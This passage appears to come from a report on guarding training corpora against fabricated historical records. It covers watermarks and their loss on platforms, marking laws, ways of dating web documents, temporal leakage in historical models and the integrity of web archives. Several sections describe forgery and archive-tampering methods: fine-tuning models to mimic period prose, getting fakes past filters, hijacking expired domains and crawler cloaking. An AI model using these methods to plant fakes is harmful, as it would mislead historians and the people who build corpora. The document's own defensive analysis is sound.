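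Signed metadata and watermarks don't help once fabricated media has been turned into text. A blogger's description of a fabricated newsreel, or an automatic transcript of it, contains neither, even if both worked perfectly in the original file.

A text watermark can show which software chose the words, but not whether the event they describe happened, so it can be misleading. If an archive used a watermarked chatbot to describe a genuine photograph from 1931, the description would carry a sign of AI origin, while a person's sincere account of the Harwick newsreel, written without AI, would not.

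### What platforms do with the marks

Several groups have uploaded marked files to see what platforms do with them. Most of the tests measured how often a platform displayed an "AI" label, not whether the mark survived. The two can differ because a platform can read a credential, label the post and then delete the credential from the file.

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded one video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. All eight removed the Content Credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, and only in a description that viewers had to open. The same month, the online publication Indicator reported a larger test of 516 AI posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or about a third.

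Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms. These are the shares that each platform labelled:

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
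| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
| X | – | 41% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |

The second column covers only 59 uploads, and the two tests used different tools, so the table can't show how much any platform improved. Some failures come from poor coordination. In March, Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, according to the press standards body IPTC. Labels were less common outside the upload tests. When Rijsbosch and colleagues examined posts on subjects such as war and elections, only 33% of the deepfakes they identified had a platform label.

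The researchers also downloaded their test files again, which comes closest to measuring what a later collector of pictures would get. Most of the original marks were gone. The main exceptions were the signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools detect, which is consistent with watermarks surviving where metadata doesn't. TikTok consistently added its own credential to files it had labelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues don't report what percentage of each kind of mark survived, and 17 files would be too few for a precise figure.

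Gowal and colleagues expect people to run watermark detectors on most shared web content, including scraped training data. None of the corpus filters described earlier checks for Content Credentials or hidden watermarks. Some developers of image models do use AI-image detectors, but these classify a picture by its appearance, not by a deliberately added mark.

### Old records have no marks

A photograph taken in 1915 or a clerk's record from 1891 was made long before signed metadata and SynthID watermarks existed. A program that checks only for these marks therefore cannot distinguish a genuine record from an unmarked fake.

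How much the absence of a mark means depends on how many fakes keep theirs. If *c* is the share of fakes with a mark that the detector can still find, and genuine records never have one, then

odds that an unmarked item is fake = odds before checking × (1 − *c*)

Suppose that one in ten images presented as photographs of Gallipoli is fake, and that every fake was marked when it was generated. If no marks survive, an unmarked picture still has a 10% chance of being fake. If 30% survive, the chance is about 7%, and if 95% survive, it is about 0.6%. Platforms usually remove Content Credentials when an image is uploaded, which is close to the first case. Watermarks could survive more often, but they only help with fakes from generators that add them.

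OpenAI's checking tool gives no verdict when it finds nothing. Its documentation lists several possible reasons for finding nothing, including a damaged watermark or the use of an older OpenAI model or another company's generator.

Missing metadata could eventually become a warning sign for new photographs. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that checkers would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious to deter people from stripping it. That would require all content, including genuine content, to carry credentials. The same policy would cast suspicion on nearly every historical record made before the 2020s. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

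Finding a mark is much more informative than not finding one. If a photograph supposedly taken in 1915 contains a watermark from a generator released in 2025, AI software produced or altered at least part of it. But the original could still be genuine, because people use the same tools to colour and repair old photographs.

### What archives are doing

An archive can't give an old record a credential from the time it was made, but it can sign a scan of the record today. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) describes a Library of Congress working group on this, which has been running since January 2025. The group, C2PA for G+LAM, brings together government bodies, libraries, archives and museums. Its questions include how to certify that an online copy of a record is accurate and complete, and how to show that a record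 is authentic after staff have blacked out private details. The group also sends feedback to C2PA so that the standard better fits long-term preservation.

The Library of Congress white paper *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains why institutions like the Library should care about the subject, but it is explicitly not a manual. It calls for research, partnerships and advocacy with industry, so most of the practical work remains to be done.

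Film researchers have concentrated on disclosure. In guidelines published in 2024, the Archival Producers Alliance, whose members find archive material for documentaries, asked film-makers to be open with audiences about generated material.

Signing a scan helps with some disputes. People have commented under the Auschwitz museum's genuine photographs that they are AI-generated. If the museum signed its files, a doubter could confirm that a picture came from the museum and that nobody had altered it since. Evidence that the original print is authentic would still have to come from the museum's records and expertise. If staff mistook a forged letter for a genuine one and signed the scan, the credential would still be valid.

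Signatures can also stop validating over time. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Expired certificates had made some other files unverifiable within months. An archive that plans to keep a scan for a century would have to renew its signatures or keep separate proof of when it made them, such as independent timestamps.

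### The legal duties in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, including text. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must also visibly disclose that the content was made with AI.

The legal definition of a deepfake is broad enough to cover much fabricated history. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that, under European Commission guidelines from July 2026, a realistic picture can qualify if its subject "could have plausibly existed". A picture of an invented Holocaust victim or of Solomon Fairfax would probably meet that test. But the disclosure duty exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity, and generators the law doesn't cover will keep producing unmarked files.

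The EU also has a code of practice that sets out how companies can comply, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the Act are binding either way. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, places a looser obligation on the largest platforms. It requires them to reduce serious risks and suggests labels as one way to do so.

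California's AI Transparency Act took effect for large AI providers in August 2026. It requires hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, but not in text. From 1 January 2027, an amendment signed in October 2025 will require large platforms to make information about a file's origin "conspicuously available", as quoted in The Washington Post. The amendment will also forbid platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data where they can feasibly keep it, so more of this data may survive uploads.

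China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and marks in file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for those marks.

None of these laws puts marks on the fakes that people published before the rules applied. Those files remain on the web and in old crawls.

### What a corpus builder can do with a mark

A developer who finds a mark can exclude the item, give it less weight in training or keep it with a tag. How well this works depends heavily on the share of marks that survive. In the example of the miners' strike of 1891, suppose again that 20 genuine documents give the right year and 200 fakes give 1894. If a detector can still find marks on 60% of the fakes, excluding those leaves 80 fakes, four times the number of genuine documents.

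Excluding the marked documents leaves 80 fakes and 20 genuine records. A model that copies these frequencies would still give the false year, 1894, a probability of 80%, down from 91%. If the developer instead gives each marked document a tenth of the normal weight, the fakes have a total weight of 80 + 12 = 92, and the probability is 92/112, or 82%. Exclusion would have to remove more than 90% of the fakes to make the true year more likely than the false one.

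False alarms make this harder. If the detector also flagged 8 of the 20 genuine records, excluding the flagged records would leave 80 fakes and 12 genuine records, and the false year would have a probability of 87%. Even a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% could remove nearly six million unmarked pictures from a dataset the size of LAION-5B, which has 5.86 billion.

Excluding marked material also removes honest reconstructions, restored photographs and accurate pages that someone polished with a chatbot. Giving it less weight is a reasonable compromise when the mark is a poor guide to accuracy, as with text watermarks. Exclusion is easier to justify for a supposed historical photograph whose credential identifies it as wholly generated. The developer should then also check the surrounding page, because removing the picture leaves behind any text that describes it as real.

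Developers can put a tag in the training text, though earlier experiments suggest that a model may learn a plausible claim despite a warning beside it. They can also store the detector's name, version and score in a separate record for each document. Later developers could then choose a different threshold or restore genuine documents that the detector had wrongly flagged.

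## Establishing when a web document was made

Many fakes lose their marks of origin before they reach a corpus, and genuine old records never had any. A developer can still try to establish how old an item is. If an independent party recorded a letter in 2015, for example, no chatbot of the 2020s can have written it. But a web page comes with several dates, and most of them date something other than the letter.

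### Four dates for one letter

In an invented example, a local history website publishes a scan and transcript of a letter from Edith Collier, the fictional mayor of Harwick, about the cost of the town's tramway. The letter then has four dates:

| Date | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed date | 3 May 1938 | The heading of the letter |
| Publication date | 10 February 2025 | The website's owner |
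| First-seen date | 2 March 2025 | A web archive that saved the page |
| Crawl date | 6 June 2025 | The crawler that collected the page for a corpus |

The people who present the letter control its claimed date and its publication date, but the archive and the crawler are independent of them. If the archive had missed the page, the crawl date would have been the first-seen date.

A first-seen date sets a limit on how recent the letter can be:

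date of origin ≤ first-seen date

It therefore rules out every tool that appeared later. If a library had put the Collier letter online in 2015, neither ChatGPT nor the image generators that became popular in 2022 could have produced it. A person could still have forged it, just as Zhemao fabricated articles on the Chinese Wikipedia.

A first-seen date of March 2025 doesn't show whether a letter is genuine. A chatbot could have written it that winter, or a volunteer could have found it in an attic and scanned it. People are still putting large amounts of genuine old text online. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of Polish text published between 1800 and 1918. In the summer of 2026, the Polish National Library's website blocked access to the machine-read text of its old newspapers, but by November anyone could download it without logging in. An article printed in 1890 could therefore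 have a first-seen date in late 2026.

A first-seen date also applies only to what the independent party recorded. If an archive first saved the website's address in 2012, the owner could still have added the letter in 2025, so someone has to open the saved copy and check that the letter is there. A catalogue from 2009 that lists a letter from Collier dated 3 May 1938 would show that such a letter existed, but not that the transcript matches it. A book from 1974 that quotes two sentences would show only that those two sentences existed by 1974. For a disputed letter, these older printed sources may be more useful than anything on the web.

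### What each signal is worth

The date printed on a page, or stored in its code, shows only when the owner says the page appeared, and the owner can enter any date. Honest dates can also be ambiguous or imprecise. For example, 03/04/2025 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, and some forums give only a month and year.

Blog software often puts the date in the web address, where it usually stays the same when the text changes. The address may therefore date the first version of a page better than the present one, but the owner can also choose the address, including the date in it. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) shows a blog post with February 2012 in its address and a server date of 27 February 2013. Both dates could be right if someone changed the page a year after publishing it.

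That server date comes from the Last-Modified header, an optional line that a web server sends with a page. It should show when the page last changed. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found the header in about 17% of successful responses. Thompson compared the header's time with the crawl time for 7.4 million pages collected on two days in September 2023. The two times were identical for 53% of the pages and within three seconds of each other for 70%. The servers had apparently assembled most of these pages when the crawler requested them, so the header gave the time of the crawler's visit. According to SalahEldeen and Nelson, many servers also deliberately send recent dates to make search engines return more often.

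A dated link on another site or in a social media post shows that the page's address was in use by then. The page's owner can't easily change a link someone else posted, but could have replaced the page since that date.

An archived copy is better evidence because it preserves the content along with the date, provided that the archive's own copies are sound. The main problem is that archives are incomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a training corpus made from an April 2019 Common Crawl collection. The Internet Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses, in some cases many months after the page appeared. A missing copy is therefore weak evidence that a page is new.

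SalahEldeen and Nelson combined several of these signals in a tool that takes the earliest date it finds. They tested it on 1,200 pages with known dates. It produced a date for 910 of them and got the exact day right for 393. The closest date came from Google's crawl records for 370 pages, from a service for searching tweets for 236 and from web archives for 152. Links from other web pages gave the closest date for only three. The tweet service has since closed, so the tool would probably do worse today.

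Taking the earliest date makes sense when errors only make a page look newer than it is, as is mostly the case with honest pages. It is the wrong rule for forgeries, because a single false early date would override all the others. If the owner of the Harwick site set the server's header to 2010, the tool would date the page to 2010. For suspected fakes, taking the earliest date that the publisher doesn't control would be safer.

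Language and spelling can date the words themselves, which none of the other signals do. Polish print gradually changed from forms such as *komisya* to *komisja* ("commission"), and rules issued in 1918 made the newer spelling standard. But Kocur found that before the end of 1918, one newspaper in Lwów used the newer spelling in 5% of cases and another used it in 98%. Spelling is therefore useful only alongside other evidence.

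### What a strict cut-off would cost

A developer could keep only those supposed historical records that have a first-seen date before 2022. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 documents presented as records from before 1950, of which 95,000 are genuine and 5,000 are recent AI fakes. Of the genuine ones, 80,000 were online before 2022 and 15,000 arrived later. These numbers are all invented. If archives had recorded 65% of the older pages in time, the share that Dodge and colleagues found for C4, the results would be:

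| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, online before 2022 | 52,000 | 28,000 |
| Genuine, online since 2022 | 0 | 15,000 |
| AI fakes | 0 | 5,000 |

The rule removes every AI fake, but it also discards 43,000 genuine records. That is 45% of the genuine records, or 8.6 for each fake removed.

This could still be worthwhile for some events. In the example of the 1891 miners' strike, with 20 genuine documents and 200 fakes, losing nine of the genuine ones would leave 11 that all give the right year. But if a local archive had scanned all 20 since 2022, the model would learn nothing about the strike. Newly digitised archive records are most at risk, and they may be the only evidence about obscure events. The same rule, if applied to all writing about history, would also remove everything historians have published since 2022.

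### Models that should know nothing recent

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen year, to study how people used to write or to test whether a model can predict events absent from its training data. These models also provide a test of dating at scale, because their developers have to date huge collections of documents and the finished model's answers can reveal dating errors.

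The largest model described here is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*, which also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models by a team of economic historians.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | 1930 |
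| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens, Polish | 1918 |

These developers started with catalogue dates but did not rely on them alone. For Talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that uses short word sequences to spot documents with anachronisms. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues removed traces of later handling, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses.

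Kocur's audit is the most detailed. It searched for words such as "hitler" and "gestapo", for signs of modern publishing such as ISBNs, and for years after 1918. The strongest signs excluded a document outright, while weaker ones counted only if the document also used the newer spelling often enough.

This caution was necessary because many apparent anachronisms did not mean that a document was misdated. In an old encyclopedia, text recognition software had misread 1289 as 1989. A document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan would run until then. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914.

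The audit removed 3,733 of the collection's 298,102 documents, including 418 duplicates. The collection was supposed to end in 1918, but 331 documents contained the word "hitler" before the audit and none did afterwards.

### How later text gets in

Researchers call it temporal leakage when a model trained on old text shows knowledge from after its cut-off date. Wrong or misleading catalogue dates are one cause. For example, the catalogue may list a volume of a journal or yearbook under the year the series began, rather than the year the volume was published. TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, five years after its cut-off. Luo and colleagues found a likely source of this knowledge in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional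 journal that started in 1789.

Reprints and translations of old works can contain newer text. The Polish library that supplied Kocur's literary texts files them by the era of the original work, so 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s entered the corpus. Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus is later text of this kind.

Old books can also contain introductions and footnotes that editors added later, as Levine and colleagues mention. A filter that dates whole documents will either keep these additions or discard the old text with them.

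Levine and colleagues found that AI systems sometimes insert modern facts when they transcribe scanned pages. Older text recognition software avoids this but makes so many mistakes that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcripts. Simple cleaning of the output raised this figure to about 70%. The Collier letter could therefore be a genuine letter from 1938 even if its transcript contains modern additions.

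### How much leaked

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws. Roosevelt took office in 1933, more than two years after the cut-off. Talkie could have guessed his name, since he was governor of New York in 1930, but it could not have guessed the laws. In their announcement, Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to the 13-billion-weight model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. They also report that the larger model could give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

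Luo and colleagues measured leakage more systematically, by asking models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. An answer passed the strict test if it gave the right year and some correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed test required only the detail. These are the pass rates for Talkie and for the TypewriterLM version with the highest leakage:

| Model | Before cut-off, strict | Before cut-off, relaxed | After cut-off, strict | After cut-off, relaxed |
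|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The leakage rates are very low, but these models also fail most questions about events they should know. Dividing the relaxed rate after the cut-off by the relaxed rate before it roughly corrects for this, and gives about 1.7% for Talkie and 3% for TypewriterLM. This assumes that the models recall leaked events as well as permitted ones, which is doubtful because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents. The true shares could therefore be higher, although lucky guesses would inflate the estimates.

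Kocur measured how unexpected later words were to the Polish models:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

A higher value means that the model assigned the text a lower probability. For the largest model, words from after 1918 scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher than words from the period. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. Kocur also gave the old-text model a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall to complete, and the model gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. A model without leakage on this subject should produce a ridiculous answer like this one.

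### Why a forgery is harder to catch

These filters mostly catch honest mistakes. A modern publisher prints an ISBN because bookshops need it, and a library stamps its name on a book to get it back. A forger has good reason to leave these marks out, and can test a fake against a published filter before releasing it. Kocur acknowledges that later text will pass the content checks if it avoids modern words and dates.

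Writing style offers a little protection against fabricated documents. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained a program on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a passage was written. They asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. The program mostly dated its continuations to the 21st century, even when the prompt included 20 examples of period prose.

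Further training worked much better. After the researchers finetuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from those years, the program's date estimates for the model's text were almost the same as for genuine passages.

Experts were harder to fool in a separate test, where they saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a period source. They chose correctly 56% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and chose the finetuned model's answer 30% of the time. Finetuning for this test used about 200 passages and cost $29.50. A developer filtering a corpus would not have a genuine answer to compare with the imitations, as the experts did. Newer models may well write better imitations.

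A forger could also use a model trained only on old text. Underwood and colleagues tested one, GPT-1914, and the date-estimating program also placed its output in the right period. Its prose was less coherent than GPT-4o's, but larger models of this kind now exist. Their developers take care to keep modern words out, which would help a forger do the same.

Leakage tests would not reveal such a forgery either. If someone planted a fake letter dated 1912 about an invented strike in TypewriterLM's corpus, the letter would contain nothing from after 1913. The model could learn the strike as fact and still get a perfect leakage score. The low rates in the table are therefore evidence about accidental dating errors but not about forgery.

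The date when an independent party first recorded a document is harder to fake than old-fashioned prose, because the forger would need a record made before the AI generator existed. A signed creation date gives similar protection, but only from the day of signing.

### When a model's knowledge ends

Dates also matter for working out whether a model could have learned a particular fake. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, but the text in a model's training data can be much older than that date suggests.

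Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For Pythia and two other models trained on the same corpus, the effective cutoff matched the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus, March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

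Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the reason and found that over 80% of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New Common Crawl collections contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Deduplication software had also missed many copies that differed only slightly. Another corpus contained Wikipedia text from other sites even though its makers had excluded Wikipedia's own site.

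Other sites' copies of Zhemao's deleted hoax articles could still enter a corpus made years later, so a recent crawl date doesn't mean that the text includes recent corrections.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, although its stated cutoff is in mid-2024. The model gave its own cutoff as September 2021, so asking a model when its training data ends is evidently a poor way to find out. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that small versions of OLMo 2 gave up-to-date answers about some recurring facts and outdated answers about others. A single date may therefore not describe a model's knowledge well.

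Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with *FinCutBench*, which has 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They looked for the month in which a model's accuracy finished falling to a lower level. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy dropped from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. February 2025 is also the cutoff Anthropic gives for the model's reliable knowledge. But Anthropic states that the training data ran until July 2025, so a fake from spring 2025 could be in the data even though the model has little knowledge of those months.

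GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite gap. OpenAI gives its cutoff as 16 February 2026, but its accuracy did not fall to the lower level until June. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, most of the estimated dates were between March and June, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

One reason for such gaps, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), is that the stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while later training stages use newer data. The paper recommends treating the release date as the firm limit, since developers rarely change a model's weights after that. A fake that first appeared after the release can't be in the weights, so if the model repeats it, the claim probably came from retrieval or the prompt.

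For a fake that appeared earlier, the best test is to search the corpus. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus for 14-word sequences from the US central bank's policy statements and minutes. They found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none released from 2023 onwards. The most recent document they found was from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

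Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a popular method that doesn't require access to the corpus. It averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, on the theory that these will be higher if the model has trained on the text. Among documents of the same type and year, the method scored 0.54 at distinguishing those in the corpus from those outside it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In comparisons across years, it mostly picked up differences in period and document type. A researcher who used it on the Collier letter could easily mistake a convincing 1938 style for evidence that the model had trained on the letter.

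## Archives and frozen snapshots as a trusted record

A developer who can't tell individual old records from recent fakes could use a collection stored before convincing fakes became easy to make. A web crawl from 2018 can't contain images from a generator released in 2022, provided that nobody has altered the crawl since. The developer could train a model on such a collection or check later claims about the past against it.

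People sometimes compare this material to low-background steel, which was made before nuclear tests began in 1945. The tests released radioactive particles into the air, and some ended up in new steel because steelmaking uses air. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, including steel from sunken ships. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) cites a June 2023 essay by the technology blogger Matt Rickard that applied the idea to text written before AI. The comparison makes old text sound slightly more reliable than it is, because people were forging documents long before 2022, whereas steel made in 1940 contained no fallout when it was new.

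### What the collections hold

Common Crawl's web snapshots are convenient for this purpose because the organisation publishes each crawl as a separate, dated release. The early releases, which start in 2008, contained about six billion documents by July 2012, according to Stephens (2012). Later crawls were much faster, collecting 3.1 billion pages in nine days of April 2018 and 3.15 billion in about two weeks of July and August 2021.

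By February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Common Crawl had collected 240 billion captures of 70 billion web addresses (Nagel, 2023, *Common Crawl*). Nearly all of this material predates the spread of AI text. Nagel describes the crawls as samples that don't attempt to cover the whole web.

In 1996, the founder of the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, set out his plan for preserving the web. The library had archived a trillion pages by 2025 (Internet Archive, 2025). Its Wayback Machine lets readers view a page as it was on an earlier date. That total includes recent captures, so anyone who wants only older material has to select it by capture date.

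Libraries have also released scanned books for training. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public domain volumes from Harvard Library, with 242 billion tokens. Scanning began in 2006 as part of Google Books. The volumes come from a slightly larger collection, about 60% of which dates from 1820 to 1920. Another 32% had no usable date, partly because the catalogue dates of a periodical usually cover the whole series.

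The main advantage of this collection is that someone can trace the text to a physical book. Greg Leppert, who directs the project, made this point in The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?*. The team published both the original machine-read text and a cleaned version, so users can see what the cleaning changed. The team postponed the general release of the page images but offered to share them with researchers and libraries.

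*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. It includes many old books and newspapers, but also some financial documents from 2024 and transcripts of more than two million YouTube videos, so it is not a pre-AI collection. A developer who wanted only older text could filter the historical collections by the creation year in their metadata.

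Even the old text in this corpus may contain recent words. Langlais and colleagues used a language model to correct scanning errors, and report that it is generally faithful but can rewrite badly damaged passages. The corpus's copy of an 1890 newspaper could therefore include sentences written by the model. Other software replaced personal details, such as phone numbers, with realistic invented ones. Both changes are reasonable for general training data, but a collection meant to serve as evidence should also keep the unaltered text.

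### How to show that a snapshot has not changed

An old date on a collection is useful only if people can check that nobody has altered the files since. Hashes, the short codes that developers use to find exact duplicates, can provide this check. An archive could publish one hash for each file, but a large crawl would need billions. A hash tree combines all the hashes into a single code, called the root.

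In a small example with four files and two-digit hashes, the rule for combining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, add the results and keep the last two digits. File A has the hash 12 and file B has 46, so they give 7 × 12 + 3 × 46 = 222, which leaves 22. Files C and D give 58 in the same way, and combining 22 with 58 gives a root of 28.

Suppose that file B is a newspaper report of the 1891 miners' strike, and someone changes the year to 1894. The file's hash changes from 46 to 90:

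| | Original | After the change to file B |
|---|---|---|
| File A, a parish register | 12 | 12 |
| File B, the newspaper report | 46 | **90** |
| File C, a letter | 35 | 35 |
| File D, a map | 71 | 71 |
| A and B combined | 22 | **54** |
| C and D combined | 58 | 58 |
| Root | 28 | **52** |

The new root doesn't match the old one, so anyone who kept the number 28 can tell that something has changed. The intermediate hash for C and D is still 58, so the altered file must be A or B.

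A researcher can also check one file without downloading the others. To check file B, the archive supplies only the hash of A (12) and the combined hash of C and D (58). The researcher computes the hash of B, combines it with those two in turn and compares the result with the published root. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the number of files. Checking one of Harvard's 983,004 volumes would take 20 hashes, and checking one of the 3.1 billion pages from April 2018 would take 32.

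Two-digit hashes would be useless, because a forger could try about a hundred slightly different versions of a fake and expect one to match the original's hash. A standard function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

The root also has to be stored where the archive's staff can't change it, since they could otherwise alter a file and calculate a new root. The archive could publish the root in a newspaper or send it to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. Any later change to the files would then produce a root that doesn't match the record other people hold.

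However, a timestamp can't show that files were unchanged before it was made. If an archive calculates its first root in 2026 for a crawl labelled 2018, the root can reveal changes made from then on, but not during the previous eight years. Separate copies are better evidence for that period. Common Crawl lets anyone download its data for free, and more than 12,000 research papers have cited it, so old copies probably exist at many universities and companies. If several match, a forger would have had to alter all of them.

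### Changing what an archived page displays

Matching files don't guarantee that readers see the right page. A web page usually consists of many files, including pictures and scripts, and an archive has to rewrite the links between them so the page works at its new address. The page on a reader's screen therefore differs from the stored original even when nobody has tampered with it.

*Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) illustrates the danger with a private archive called "Michael's Evil Wayback". The archive captured a NASA page about carbon dioxide levels in July 2017, but a visitor who opened the same capture in October found different content.

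An outsider can sometimes make such a change too. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated this in 2017 in *Rewriting History*, using the Wayback Machine's 2011 copy of reuters.com. The copy still tried to load material from projecthaile.com, a domain nobody owned any more. The researchers bought the domain and used it to replace text and pictures for everyone who opened the archived page, without changing the Internet Archive's stored data. They chose implausible replacements and switched the attack off once they had confirmed it worked.

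A forger could use the same method to make a generated photograph appear on a news site's archived page from 2011. The method is a particular problem for pre-AI captures because the forger doesn't need to have prepared anything when the page was captured. But it works only on pages with a suitable weakness, and usually only for someone who controls a particular domain.

The Internet Archive responded by telling browsers not to load outside content into archived pages and by showing when it had captured each part of a page. An expert who sees that a picture in a 2011 page was captured in 2026 would know to investigate.

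The first change was incomplete. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested eight web archives using websites they had built to mislead them. On seven, they could alter a page after the archive had captured it. The Wayback Machine blocked outside content on its main pages but not on some others, such as an error page. A script in the captured page could open the error page inside a frame, use it to fetch new content, and rewrite the capture.

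In another attack, the captured page requested the archive's copy of a second file from a future date, in the year 2050. The archive supplied the version closest to that date, which was always the newest one, so the attacker could change the old page by having the archive save a new version of the second file.

Perma.cc, an archive run by a Harvard library group, learned in April 2025 of a weakness that let in outside content and fixed it within weeks. The Internet Archive told the researchers in May that it was still considering their findings.

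These attacks threaten fact-checkers more than developers, because a fact-checker opens the page in a browser, which runs the scripts, while a developer can extract text from the stored files without running anything. However, Kirchner and colleagues also found that websites can recognise an archive's crawler, for example by its network address, and send it a different page from the one ordinary visitors get. The archive then stores a misleading file, which a hash tree would preserve unchanged.

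### Operators, intruders and uploads

Archive.Today, which removes all scripts from the pages it saves, was the only archive in these tests that prevented changes after capture. But in February 2026, Wikipedia volunteers found that its operator had altered some of the saved pages. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that the operator was in a dispute with a blogger and had replaced one of the operator's own aliases with the blogger's name. The site had also used its visitors' browsers to flood the blog with traffic. The English Wikipedia's editors agreed to remove their almost 700,000 links to the site.

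Few pages seem to have been altered, and one editor objected that this was a single case in unusual circumstances. But an archive's readers can't easily tell which pages its operator has altered. If outsiders had held hashes of the original files, they could have checked every page for changes.

In October 2024, intruders obtained data on 31 million Internet Archive users and defaced its website with a message mocking its security, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. The organisation took the site offline for repairs, so for a time nobody could use it to check anything. It said that the attackers had exposed email addresses and encrypted passwords but that its stored data was safe (Internet Archive (2024)). There is no sign that this was wrong, and independently held hashes would let outsiders confirm such claims about stored data.

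Forgers can submit material to archives openly, without breaking in. All eight services that Kirchner and colleagues tested let users request a capture of a page, and the Internet Archive also accepts uploads of books, films and recordings. An item's presence there shows that someone had submitted it by a certain date, but not that it is authentic.

Developers take training data from such collections. Langlais and colleagues obtained about two million books from the Internet Archive. When they couldn't rely on an established institution's assurance that a work was out of copyright, they checked its legal status themselves, using information such as the author's dates and the work's date. A forged pamphlet with an early enough date could pass such a check. To exclude recent forgeries, a developer should select items by the date the archive received them rather than the date in the description.

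### Publishers that block the crawler

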